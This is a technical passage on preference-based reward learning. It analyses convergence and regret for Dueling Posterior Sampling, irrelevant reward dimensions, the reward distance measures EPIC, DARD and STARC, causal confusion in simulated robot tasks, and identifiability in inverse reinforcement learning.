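Novoseller and colleagues prove convergence by contradiction. Let v be the eigenvector of M with the smallest eigenvalue, the direction the comparisons have covered least. Suppose the variance of the sampled rewards along v never falls below some positive number. Then in every round there is a fixed chance that the reward vector drawn for the first policy points almost exactly along v and the one drawn for the second almost exactly along −v. In that case, the first policy nearly maximises the expected return under v and the second nearly minimises it.

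If those two expected returns differ, the comparison tends to add to M along v at a steady rate, so the smallest eigenvalue grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds. The variance along v is β² divided by this eigenvalue. Since β² grows only logarithmically, the variance shrinks to zero, which contradicts the assumption. The eigenvector may change from round to round, so the proof divides the unit vectors into finitely many small patches. At least one patch must contain v in a fixed fraction of the rounds, and the proof tracks the growth of M there.

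The argument works only if some pair of policies has different expected returns under v. This is condition 22 in their appendix. In the notation used here, it requires two policies π₁ and π₂ with

v · x(π₁) ≠ v · x(π₂).

If v fails the condition, no policies produce a comparison that is expected to add information about v. But v is then an irrelevant dimension, so the learner can drop the reward's component along v without changing its choice of policy.

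The proof also requires a single η > 0 such that the returns of the best and worst policies under v differ by at least η for every eigenvector v that might come up. Such an η exists for the vectors of length one in the relevant subspace. In the two-step example, the smallest gap is 1, which occurs for (0, 0, −½, ½, ½, −½), with returns of −½, ½, ½ and −½. No such η exists for the larger set of all vectors that satisfy condition 22. The all-ones vector plus a tiny relevant vector satisfies the condition, but the gap between its best and worst policies can be arbitrarily small.

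### Irrelevance with estimated dynamics

Whether a direction is irrelevant depends on the true dynamics, which the learner can only estimate. Lemma 8 in the appendix addresses this by comparing two policies computed from the sampled dynamics, one optimal for the full sampled reward and the other for that reward's projection onto the relevant subspace. After enough rounds, with high probability, the two policies have nearly the same expected return under the sampled reward and the true dynamics.

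The two policies would be equally good if the dynamics were known, because the irrelevant part of the reward would add the same amount to each policy's value. With estimated dynamics, the amounts differ slightly, and the differences shrink as the estimates improve.

These differences matter early in learning. Subtracting 20 times (1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0) from the true reward in the two-step example gives (−18, 0, 21, 23, 4, 0), and the returns of the four trajectories are still 3, 5, 4 and 0. But if the learner believes that action a leads to L with probability 0.9 and to R with probability 0.1, it values a at −18 + 0.9 × 23 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1 and b at 4, so it wrongly goes right. If it raises its estimate of the probability of reaching L to 0.99, the value of a rises to 4.81 and it goes left.

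The proof of Lemma 8 has a weak point. It relies on an error bound for reward vectors of length one, but the sampled vectors get longer as β grows, most of all along the directions that comparisons never cover. The proof therefore also requires the dynamics estimates to improve faster than β grows, which Novoseller and colleagues do not show. The all-ones vector avoids this problem because it adds h to every episode whatever the dynamics are.

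In Remark 1 they give two reasons why a dimension might be irrelevant:

- Both trajectories have h steps, so the entries of x always sum to zero. The all-ones vector is perpendicular to every observation.
- The dynamics may fix the expected number of visits to some state, whatever the policy. A bonus for every action in that state then adds the same amount to every policy's expected return.

Both causes apply to the two-step example. The all-ones vector is irrelevant, and so is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), because every episode visits s0 once. Their difference is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), a bonus for any second step. These vectors account for only two of the three irrelevant dimensions. The third, (1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0), is irrelevant for a different reason: the number of visits to L depends on the policy, but it always equals the number of times the agent takes a. Remark 1 gives its two causes only as examples,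 and the full list comes from the flow equations behind the shaping theorem.

### Projecting the example's reward

The three vectors (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0) span the irrelevant subspace of the two-step example. The relevant subspace also has three dimensions. The mutually perpendicular vectors below span it, and each corresponds to one of the agent's choices. To project r onto the relevant subspace, we multiply each of these vectors u by (r · u)/(u · u) and add the results.

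| Choice | Vector u | r · u | u · u | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d rather than c in L | (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| c rather than d in R | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Left rather than right | (2, −2, 1, 1, −1, −1) | 4 | 12 | 1/3 |

The relevant part of the reward is therefore

(2/3, −2/3, −2/3, 4/3, 5/3, −7/3).

Under the projected reward, the returns of a-c, a-d, b-c and b-d are 0, 2, 1 and −3, each 3 less than the original returns of 3, 5, 4 and 0. The projection removes the component (4/3, 2/3, 5/3, 5/3, 7/3, 7/3), which gives every trajectory a return of 3.

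Shaping with the optimal values turned r into (0, −1, −2, 0, 0, −4), which also differs from r only along irrelevant dimensions. The projection is the shortest such vector, with a length of about 3.4, compared with 4.6 for the shaped vector and 5.5 for r.

This matters for the regression because the λI term in M penalises long reward vectors. In the two-step example, r̂ is always a combination of the count differences that people have compared, so it has no irrelevant part. With the linear link and c = 0.1, r̂ converges to one tenth of the projection if the comparisons keep covering all three relevant directions, but it never converges to one tenth of r.

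### Directions that the comparisons never cover

Novoseller and colleagues state as Proposition 2 that, with high probability, the sampled rewards converge to the true rewards. Read literally, this is false in every problem they consider. The all-ones vector is perpendicular to every x, so M keeps its initial value λ in that direction. The variance of the sampled rewards there is β²/λ, which increases as β grows.

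We can calculate the size of the effect from their formula for β, using λ = 1, a failure probability of 0.05, and bounds of 1 on both the noise and the length of the reward vector. People again make three kinds of comparison: a-d with a-c, b-c with b-d, and a-d with b-c. The table gives the standard deviation of the sampled rewards.

| Comparisons of each kind | Along any irrelevant direction | Along the least-covered relevant direction |
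|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 0.18 |

After 3,000 answers, the rewards that the learner samples are further from converging, across all six numbers, than they were at the start. But its estimates of the differences in return between trajectories, which are all it needs, have become much more precise.

To allow for this, Novoseller and colleagues assume after Remark 1, "without loss of generality", that the sampled rewards have been projected onto the relevant subspace and that all the eigenvectors of M lie in it. By Proposition 2, the relevant part of the sampled rewards then converges to the relevant part of the true rewards. That is enough for Theorem 1, by which the probability of choosing the optimal policy approaches 1.

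The assumption holds for the two-step example. Its transitions are deterministic and it has one starting state, so every trajectory's count vector is also the expected count vector of some policy. Each x is therefore the difference between two policies' expected count vectors and lies in the relevant subspace. M maps each subspace into itself and equals λ times the identity on the irrelevant one, so we can choose eigenvectors that each lie in one of the two subspaces.

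### A random starting state

The assumption can fail when visit counts are constant only on average. Suppose the episode starts at random in L or R, with equal probability, and the agent then acts once. The four remaining rewards, in the order (L,c), (L,d), (R,c), (R,d), have true values (1, 3, 4, 0). Under every policy, the expected number of visits to each state is one half. The vector (1, 1, −1, −1), which adds 1 to both rewards in L and subtracts 1 from both in R, is therefore irrelevant, because it adds zero to every policy's expected return.

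A single comparison can still reveal this vector if one trajectory starts in L and the other in R, because adding the vector changes the difference between their returns by 2, and people answer differently. With enough answers, the learner can find out how starting in L compares with starting in R, although the agent can't control where it starts.

The eigenvectors of M no longer separate either. As the learner settles on the best actions, d in L and c in R, about half of the pairs consist of two identical trajectories and tell it nothing. In the rest, x is (0, 1, −1, 0) or its negative, which is the sum of an irrelevant and a relevant vector of equal length:

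(0, 1, −1, 0) = ½(1, 1, −1, −1) + ½(−1, 1, −1, 1).

The eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue therefore becomes nearly parallel to (0, 1, −1, 0). This vector satisfies condition 22, because d does better than c in L when the vector is the reward, but it does not lie in the relevant subspace. Projecting the sampled rewards does not move the eigenvectors of M into that subspace.

Growth in vᵀMv no longer guarantees that the learner is becoming certain about v. Suppose v = ½(−1, 1, −1, 1) and all the comparisons are between (L,d) and (R,c). With λ = 1 and m such comparisons, vᵀMv is 1 + m, which grows without limit. But the variance along v, leaving out the factor β², is 1 − m/(1 + 2m), which never falls below one half. The person's preference between (L,d) and (R,c) could be due to the starting states or to the actions, and only comparisons that involve (L,c) or (R,d) can separate the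 two explanations.

So the step from projected rewards to eigenvectors in the relevant subspace does not hold in general. Using the determinant of M instead of its eigenvectors still leads to the conclusion, at least when the dynamics are known.

Each comparison multiplies det M by 1 + xᵀM⁻¹x. The length of x is at most 2h, so det M grows no faster than a power of the number of rounds n, and the sum of the terms xᵀM⁻¹x grows no faster than log n. For two given policies, the average of x is the difference between their expected visit counts, so it lies in the relevant subspace even when x itself does not. By Jensen's inequality, the average of xᵀM⁻¹x is at least its value at the average x.

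Suppose the variance of the sampled rewards stayed above some α > 0 along a relevant direction, and let u be the relevant direction where it is largest. As in the original proof, there is a fixed chance that, after projection, one sampled reward points almost along u and the other almost along −u. The two policies then differ by at least η/3 in expected return under u, so xᵀM⁻¹x averages at least (α/β²)(η/3)² in such a round. Because β² grows like log n, the sum of these terms would be of order n/log n, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. The variance must therefore shrink to zero along every relevant direction.

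The same reasoning applies to random transitions later in an episode. It requires no assumption about the eigenvectors, but it doesn't show what happens along irrelevant directions. Comparisons determine the reward along some of those directions, such as (1, 1, −1, −1) above, but can never determine it along others, such as the all-ones vector.

### The regret rate

Regret is the total shortfall in expected return, relative to the optimal policy, of all the policies the learner runs. With probability 1 − δ, for a chosen failure probability δ, Novoseller and colleagues obtain an asymptotic rate of

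S√(2AT log A)

for the expected regret after T actions, with S states and A actions per state. The average loss per action therefore tends to zero. They believed this to be the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning.

For each round, the proof compares the square of the expected shortfall with the information the learner gains about which policy is optimal. If the ratio of the first to the second never exceeds Γ, the learner cannot keep losing return without also learning which policy is best, and the information it can gain is finite. The paper shows that Γ is eventually at most SA/2, half the number of rewards.

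Irrelevant dimensions allow a tighter bound. The SA in the original bound comes from the rank of a matrix built from differences between expected visit counts. All these differences lie in the relevant subspace, so the dimension of that subspace also bounds the rank. For the two-step example, this lowers the bound on Γ from 3 to 1.5 and the bound on regret by a factor of √2. The tighter bound holds even though the learner never identifies the relevant dimensions.

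The rate holds only in the limit, because the dynamics estimates also have to converge. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) give what they describe as the first finite-time analysis for general problems of this kind. They also show that a unique optimal policy may not exist when preferences over trajectories are deterministic. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (AISTATS 2026) still uses posterior sampling. Its learner starts from an existing set of comparisons, possibly from an unreliable rater, and then explores only to identify the best policy.

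### Three simulated environments

Novoseller and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the 2020 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, tested the algorithm in three simulated environments. They ran each method 100 times and generated the preferences from hidden rewards with varying amounts of noise.

- RiverSwim has six states and two actions. A small reward is easy to find by always taking one action, while the best policy always takes the other and heads for a distant goal.
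- The random decision processes have ten states and five actions, with sparse transitions and rewards.
- In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Every step has a reward of −1, and an episode ends at the goal or after 500 steps.

The experiments compared Dueling Posterior Sampling with an earlier preference-based method, Every-Visit Preference Monte Carlo, and with a posterior sampling algorithm that receives the actual rewards, which served as an upper limit. Dueling Posterior Sampling clearly beat the preference-based method and came close to the upper limit. In RiverSwim, most versions did best with moderately noisy answers, because nearly noiseless ones made it harder to escape the small reward.

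These simulations omit the factor β because it led to too much exploration, so the regression used for the results differs slightly from the one in the theorem. Without β, the spread of the sampled rewards along an uncovered direction stays constant instead of growing.

Replacing the linear regression with Gaussian processes, which share information between similar states and actions, often gave the best results. One of these versions labels each preferred trajectory ½ and each rejected one −½, then fits the two separately instead of fitting their difference. This also reduces the learner's uncertainty about the all-ones direction, but only because the labels average zero in every pair, not because people gave any information about the level of the rewards. This unfounded certainty does no harm when episodes have equal length.

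The theory does not cover Mountain Car because its episodes vary in length. The entries of x therefore need not sum to zero, and the all-ones vector is relevant. The true reward in Mountain Car is the all-ones vector multiplied by −1, so a learner that removed this direction because of Remark 1 would remove the entire objective. Novoseller and colleagues report that their algorithm succeeded in Mountain Car, and the regression they describe for the simulations does not include this projection.

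None of the experiments in the three environments tested irrelevant dimensions separately. The results show how well the policies performed, and reward errors in the irrelevant dimensions would not affect that performance. A direct test would measure the error of the estimated rewards in the relevant and irrelevant subspaces, or compare runs with and without the projection.

### Identified or not, relevant or not

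Feedback may or may not identify a direction, and that direction may or may not matter for the choice of policy. All four combinations occur. The cases in the table come from the two-step example, but the starting state is random for (1, 1, −1, −1).

A learner that chooses its own policies, as in Dueling Posterior Sampling, can avoid leaving a relevant dimension of the reward unidentified. If two policies have different expected returns under v, then some pair of trajectories must also have different returns under v, and the learner can determine the reward along v by comparing such pairs. A learner that receives a fixed set of comparisons can't choose which pairs to compare, so it may leave a relevant dimension unidentified.

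| | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Identified** | (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0), if people compare a-c with a-d. The learner needs this direction to choose between c and d in L, and can estimate it. | (1, 1, −1, −1), if chance picks the starting state and people compare trajectories from L and R. The learner can estimate it, but the policy does not depend on it. |
| **Not identified** | (2, −2, 1, 1, −1, −1), if people compare a-c only with a-d, and b-c only with b-d. The learner may choose the wrong first action, and more answers of these kinds will not help. | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), whichever trajectories people compare. The learner cannot estimate it and does not need to. |

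## Measuring reward error only where it counts, from 2020

Benchmarks for reward learning usually come with a known true reward, so researchers can measure how far a learned reward is from it. The obvious measure is the length of the difference between the two vectors, but it fully counts errors that never change the optimal policy. In the two-step example, the reward (−18, 0, 21, 23, 4, 0) is 34.6 away from the true reward (2, 0, 1, 3, 4, 0), yet every trajectory has the same return under both. The reward (1.74, 0.26, 1, 2.74, 4.26, 0) is only 0.52 away, but it makes b-c the best trajectory, by 4.52 to 4.48.

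A small plain distance does limit how much return an agent can lose. The visit counts of two policies in the example differ by a vector of length at most 2, so an agent that maximises a reward at distance d from the true one loses at most 2d. Whether that is a lot depends on how much return there was to lose. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward multiplied by a tiny number is close to its own negative. If the true reward is 0.01r and the learned one is −0.01r, they are only 0.11 apart, but an agent that maximises the learned reward chooses b-d and loses 0.05, the whole difference between the best and worst trajectories.

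The usual alternative was to train a policy on the learned reward and score that policy with the true reward. This takes a lot of computation, and the policy may score badly only because training failed.

### EPIC, 2020

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which they believed was the first method for evaluating rewards quantitatively without training a policy.

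EPIC first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with a canonical version:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′) ].

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and A is a random action. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers both the reward for leaving s and the average reward for leaving s by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way, and the last term cancels any remaining constants.

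For the two-step example, we treat the end of the episode as a fourth state with zero reward and set γ to 1. The average reward for leaving a state is 1 in s0 and 2 in both L and R. The canonical version adds the next state's average to each reward and subtracts the current state's, which gives (3, 1, −1, 1, 2, −2) apart from a constant.

The second step removes scale. EPIC draws transitions from a chosen coverage distribution, computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards, and sets the distance to √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance ranges from 0 for perfect correlation to 1 for perfect anticorrelation. Shaping, positive scaling and constant shifts don't change it.

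Gleave and colleagues proved a bound on regret, which here means the true return that an agent loses by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. Suppose that, at every time step, the optimal policies for the true reward R and the learned reward make each transition with at most K times its probability under the coverage distribution. Then

regret ≤ 16K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward. The bound is loose. With 10 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, the theorem guarantees only that K is at most 400. For γ = 0.95 the bound is then 128,000 times the size of the reward times the distance.

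EPIC also ignores the transition dynamics, so the distances it gives still hold if the dynamics change, but this means it requires a reward for every conceivable transition, including impossible ones. The reward (−18, 0, 21, 23, 4, 0) can be extended to impossible transitions in more than one way. One version gives −18 for action a wherever a leads. Another, produced by potential shaping, subtracts 20 for entering L, whichever action led there. The two agree on every transition that can occur in the example, but EPIC gives the first a distance of 0.36 from the true reward and the second a distance of zero.

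### DARD, 2022

Impossible transitions cause more trouble when the reward is a neural network, because nothing in the training data determines its output there. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, draws next states from a model of the environment instead of drawing them independently:

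C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″) ],

where S′ follows s and S″ follows s′ under the model. The last term still pairs some states that cannot follow each other, but they are usually close. DARD uses the same correlation as EPIC and has the same invariances.

In a simulated robot-arm task called Reacher, Wulfe and colleagues compared a reward network fitted directly to reward values with one fitted to preferences. Policies trained on the directly fitted network had an average return of 82.3, about the same as with the true reward, while those trained on the preference network averaged 32.8. Yet on transitions from random behaviour, EPIC gave the directly fitted network a larger distance from the true reward (0.182) than the preference network (0.165). DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.050 and 0.064. So much of the error EPIC measured in the better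 network must have been irrelevant to the choice of policy.

DARD works poorly where neighbouring transitions have almost identical rewards, because small errors in the reward model then dominate the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for DARD. Skalse and colleagues later gave an example in which DARD is positive although the choice of policy cannot matter. In it, three states follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, and two rewards are zero on every possible transition but differ on impossible ones. DARD is positive because its last term includes some of those impossible transitions.

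### STARC, 2023

Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances between rewards called Standardised Reward Comparison, or STARC. Each distance is computed in three steps. The first applies a linear canonicalisation to both rewards that removes potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which together account for every irrelevant dimension when all states are reachable. The second divides each canonicalised reward by its size under any chosen norm, and the third measures the distance between the two normalised rewards.

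If size is measured by Euclidean length, the smallest canonical version of a reward is its projection onto the relevant subspace, as in the analysis of Dueling Posterior Sampling. STARC then compares only the directions of the projected vectors.

Computing the projection requires the full dynamics, so Skalse and colleagues also offer a version that needs only samples. It fixes any policy, estimates its value function V, and replaces each reward with the expected value of

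R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′).

For an agent that acts at random in the two-step example, V is 3 at s0 and 2 at both L and R. The canonical reward is (1, −1, −1, 1, 2, −2). DARD gives the same vector here because the episodes have only two steps.

Two theorems support the family. Take any two policies π₁ and π₂ such that the learned reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. The true return lost by switching from π₁ to π₂ is at most

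U × (best true return − worst true return) × d,

where d is the STARC distance and U depends on the environment but not on the rewards. Conversely, some such pair loses at least L times the same product, for another positive constant L. A distance with both properties can differ from STARC only by bounded factors, and it is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC has neither property. The two-step example shows how the upper bound fails. Subtracting 1,000 times (1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0) from both r and −r gives (−998, 0, 1001, 1003, 4, 0) and (−1002, 0, 999, 997, −4, 0), which rank the four trajectories in opposite orders. If each reward again depends only on the state and action, their EPIC distance is 0.006, because the large part they share dominates the correlation. This doesn't contradict the 2020 theorem, whose bound grows with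 the size of the reward, but it means that optimizing one reward can give the lowest possible return under the other even when their EPIC distance is small.

The table below gives each distance for six learned rewards, with equal weight on all six state-action pairs. The STARC column uses the projection and half the distance between the normalised vectors, so the last three columns share a scale from 0 to 1.

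| Learned reward | Best trajectory | Regret | Plain | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 2, 6, 8, 0) | a-d | 0 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−18, 0, 21, 23, 4, 0) | a-d | 0 | 34.6 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 1, 3, −100, 0) | a-d | 0 | 104 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| (1.74, 0.26, 1, 2.74, 4.26, 0) | b-c | 1 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| (2, 2, 1, 3, 4, 0) | b-c | 1 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
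| (−2, 0, −1, −3, −4, 0) | b-d | 5 | 11.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third row shows that all these distances count reward errors even when the best trajectory leads by enough to stay best. A reward of −100 for (R,c) is badly wrong, but a-d remains the best trajectory, so an agent that maximises this reward loses nothing. The STARC distance is large because the reward ranks other policies wrongly, for example b-c below b-d. A small STARC distance is necessary for ranking all policies well, but not for choosing the best one.

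To compare the distances in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in random processes with 32 states and 4 actions. They measured how well each distance correlated with the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the value-function version of STARC. However, estimates of the STARC distance from samples can be far off. In Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was about 0.9 on a scale up to 2, although the exact distance is zero. The estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order.

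More recent work addresses computation and sparse data. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that estimating a value function can take as much computation as the policy learning these distances were meant to avoid. They also note that a dataset may contain few transitions. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their distance adds further averaging terms to the canonicalisation to handle missing transitions. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) instead measures error relative to the intended use of the reward, such as planning in one particular decision process.

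### Why a good fit does not bound regret

Researchers can measure a learned reward's distance from the true reward only on benchmarks. Elsewhere, they can see only how well the learned reward fits its data, and a reward with an excellent fit can still be far from the true one.

Let r̂ be the learned reward, π̂ its optimal policy and π* the truly optimal one. Since r̂ ranks π̂ at least as high as π*,

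regret ≤ (r − r̂) · (x(π*) − x(π̂)).

Suppose the training data contain each state-action pair with frequency D(s,a), and let ε be the average absolute reward error over those data. If no entry of x(π*) − x(π̂) exceeds K × D(s,a) in absolute value, then the regret is at most Kε. The constant K measures coverage, as it does in the EPIC theorem. Without a limit on K, a small ε does not guarantee low regret.

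In the two-step example, suppose that one training trajectory in 500 is b-d, so (R,d) makes up one step in 1,000. Suppose also that a learned reward is correct everywhere except at (R,d), where it is 5.1 instead of 0. Its average error is 0.0051. Only about 0.4% of randomly drawn pairs compare b-d with something else, so this reward predicts more than 99% of noiseless comparisons correctly. But an agent that maximises it chooses b-d and has a regret of 5, the maximum possible. Here K is 1,000 and the bound is 5.1, so it is nearly exact. If b-d were even rarer, the average error would be closer to zero, but the regret would remain 5.

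Like any error that causes regret, this one has a relevant component. The learner could have corrected the error with enough comparisons involving b-d.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward with this flaw, called Mirage, to test EPIC. In their maze, an agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matched the true reward except near a single distant state, where it was higher than at the goal. Agents acting randomly seldom reached that state, and expert agents almost never did. On transitions from random behaviour, Mirage had an EPIC distance of 0.017 from the true reward, compared with 0.069 for a reward learned from preferences. Policies trained on Mirage had a true return of −30.4, while those trained on the preference-based reward had −5.57, close to the −5.19 achieved with the true reward. When they mixed random and expert behaviour, the data covered the distant state and the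 distance for Mirage rose to 0.397.

### Causal confusion in robot tasks, 2022

Such errors can arise without anyone planting them. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked for them in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

They trained an expert policy on the true reward and added random actions at six levels, from none to all, which produced 324 trajectories of varying quality. The true reward determined which trajectory was preferred in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They trained a neural network to learn a reward from these preferences, then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps. The test set had 1,770 comparisons between 60 other trajectories. The table gives averages over three runs.

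| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | True return, learned reward | True return, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | −47.2 | 248.4 |

Poor optimisation cannot explain these results. In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did. In feeding, for example, their returns were 277 and 124.

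In the feeding task, almost every training trajectory approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicted the preferences about as well as the absolute distance. The reward network learned the signed distance, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, faster arm movement was slightly correlated with higher reward in the data, and the trained robot spun its arm at speeds that rarely appeared in the data. In both cases, the learned reward was wrong in a relevant direction that the comparisons covered poorly.

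In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues found that noise in the preferences made the learned reward less accurate on the states the policy visited while learning, even though it was more accurate on the training data. On the policy's states, the EPIC distance to the true reward was 0.164 with noisy preferences and 0.130 with perfect ones. On the training data, the distances were 0.136 and 0.165. These gaps are small and come from three runs, but the same reversal appeared when a larger reward network was compared with a smaller one.

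Poor coverage doesn't explain every failure. In another version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward network. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. The EPIC distance was 0.684 on the training data and 0.699 on the policy's states, so the error was already nearly as large on the training data. The comparisons reflected spilled food, but the network had no input that could represent it. In the scratching task, the inputs contained all the necessary information, but performance improved sharply only when they added a feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

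In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, however, the reward learned from the largest dataset correctly preferred the expert policy, so the weak results came from the policy training. Tien and colleagues attribute this correct preference to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats failures in reward learning as confusion between correlated causes. It cites CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent may learn to run right instead of to collect coins.

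Tien and colleagues also tried two remedies. They first used a second network to detect states unlike the training data and penalised the policy for visiting them, but the policy exploited that network's errors too and did worse. They then sampled ten trajectories from the current policy, added comparisons involving them, and retrained briefly, repeating this 50 times. This should improve coverage of the states the policy visits, but performance remained poor despite low test error. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and it doesn't show whether more comparisons or longer retraining would have worked.

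## When the environment changes and ignored components begin to matter, from 2021

Which reward dimensions are irrelevant depends on the transition dynamics, so ignoring them is safe only while the dynamics stay the same. In the two-step example, each of the four trajectories has the same return under the true reward r = (2, 0, 1, 3, 4, 0) as under r′ = (−2, 0, 5, 7, 4, 0). Comparing the trajectories therefore cannot distinguish r from r′, and an agent that maximises either one takes a and then d.

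Now suppose action b begins to slip and leads to L half the time. After the first step, the agent can earn at most 3 in L and 4 in R under r, or 7 in L and 4 in R under r′.

| First action | Expected return under r | Expected return under r′ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 + 3 = 5 | −2 + 7 = 5 |
| b | ½(3 + 4) = 3.5 | ½(7 + 4) = 5.5 |

An agent that maximises r still takes a, but one that maximises r′ switches to b, whose true return of 3.5 is 1.5 lower than a's.

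Compared with r, the reward r′ is 4 higher for either action in L and 4 lower for action a. The two changes cancel as long as a is the only way into L. Once b also leads to L, the agent can take b and get the extra 4 without the reduction. The shaping theorem's guarantee for all dynamics doesn't cover this case, because r′ − r equals the expected shaping term only under the old dynamics.

In both environments, the irrelevant subspace has three dimensions. The slip changes the vector (1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0) to (1, ½, −1, −1, 0, 0), and (0, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1) to (0, ½, 0, 0, −1, −1). The two subspaces share only two dimensions, spanned by (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). The first vector adds the same bonus to every first step and the second adds the same bonus to every second step, so both stay irrelevant whatever the probabilities that a and b lead to L or R.

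Projecting the reward onto the old relevant subspace doesn't solve the problem. The rewards r and r′ have the same projection, (2/3, −2/3, −2/3, 4/3, 5/3, −7/3), which favours a by 2 to 0.83 after the slip. Choosing a is right if the true reward is r but wrong if it is r′. Any rule that picks one reward to represent both will fail for one of them.

### One reward for every value function

The same ambiguity affects learners that watch an expert instead of asking for comparisons. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) described it exactly for experts who maximise expected return plus λ times the entropy of their choices. They assumed that the learner knows λ, the discount, the dynamics and the expert's full policy π, so only the reward is unknown.

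Such an expert takes action a in state s with probability exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). Here V(s) is the value of the state, including the entropy bonus, and Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The policy therefore reveals Q − V, but not how much of Q comes from the immediate reward and how much from the future. For any choice of numbers v(s), one per state, exactly one reward function makes π optimal and gives the states those values:

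f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(next state)].

Two rewards that explain the same policy differ only in v, and this difference is potential shaping. With S states and A actions, S of the reward's SA dimensions stay free, as in the flow equations.

In the two-step example with λ = 1, the expert takes a 75% of the time, d in L 88% of the time, and c in R 98% of the time. Setting the values of s0, L and R to 5.41, 3.13 and 4.02 recovers r. Raising the value of L by 4, to 7.13, gives r′. Setting all three to zero gives the logarithms of the expert's action probabilities:

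(−0.29, −1.39, −2.13, −0.13, −0.02, −4.02).

An entropy-regularised agent that optimises this last reward at the same λ repeats the expert's action probabilities under any dynamics, because every state has a value of zero in every environment. It takes action a 75% of the time whether or not action b slips. The reward therefore transfers no better than a copy of the expert's policy. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume a constant value function, which amounts to assuming that the expert is short-sighted.

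### A second environment or discount rate

We can distinguish immediate from future reward by observing the same expert after b begins to slip. Under the original dynamics, the log-odds of choosing a over b are 1.11 for both r and r′. The slip adds ½(V(R) − V(L)) to these log-odds. The expert's probability of taking a then rises from 75% to 83% if the reward is r, but falls to 39% if it is r′.

Observing an expert with a different discount rate would also distinguish r from r′. With a discount of ½, r gives a-d a return of 3.5 and b-c a return of 2, while r′ gives them 1.5 and 2. Under r′, action a gives up reward now for more later, so an impatient expert finds it less attractive.

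Cao and colleagues give a general condition for two environments, with transition probabilities P and P̃ and discounts γ and γ̃. They call the pair value-distinguishing if the equations

w(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′|s,a)w̃(s′), for all s and a,

have no solutions except those in which w or w̃ is constant. Each side is the expected shaping from some potential, up to sign. The condition thus requires that the two environments share no irrelevant dimension except a constant shift. If it holds, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant, unless no reward explains both.

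We can also state this as a rank condition. The flow-equation matrices M and M̃ each have S rows, SA columns and rank S. Both row spaces contain the constant shift, so stacking the two matrices gives a matrix of rank at most 2S − 1. The pair is value-distinguishing exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2S − 1.

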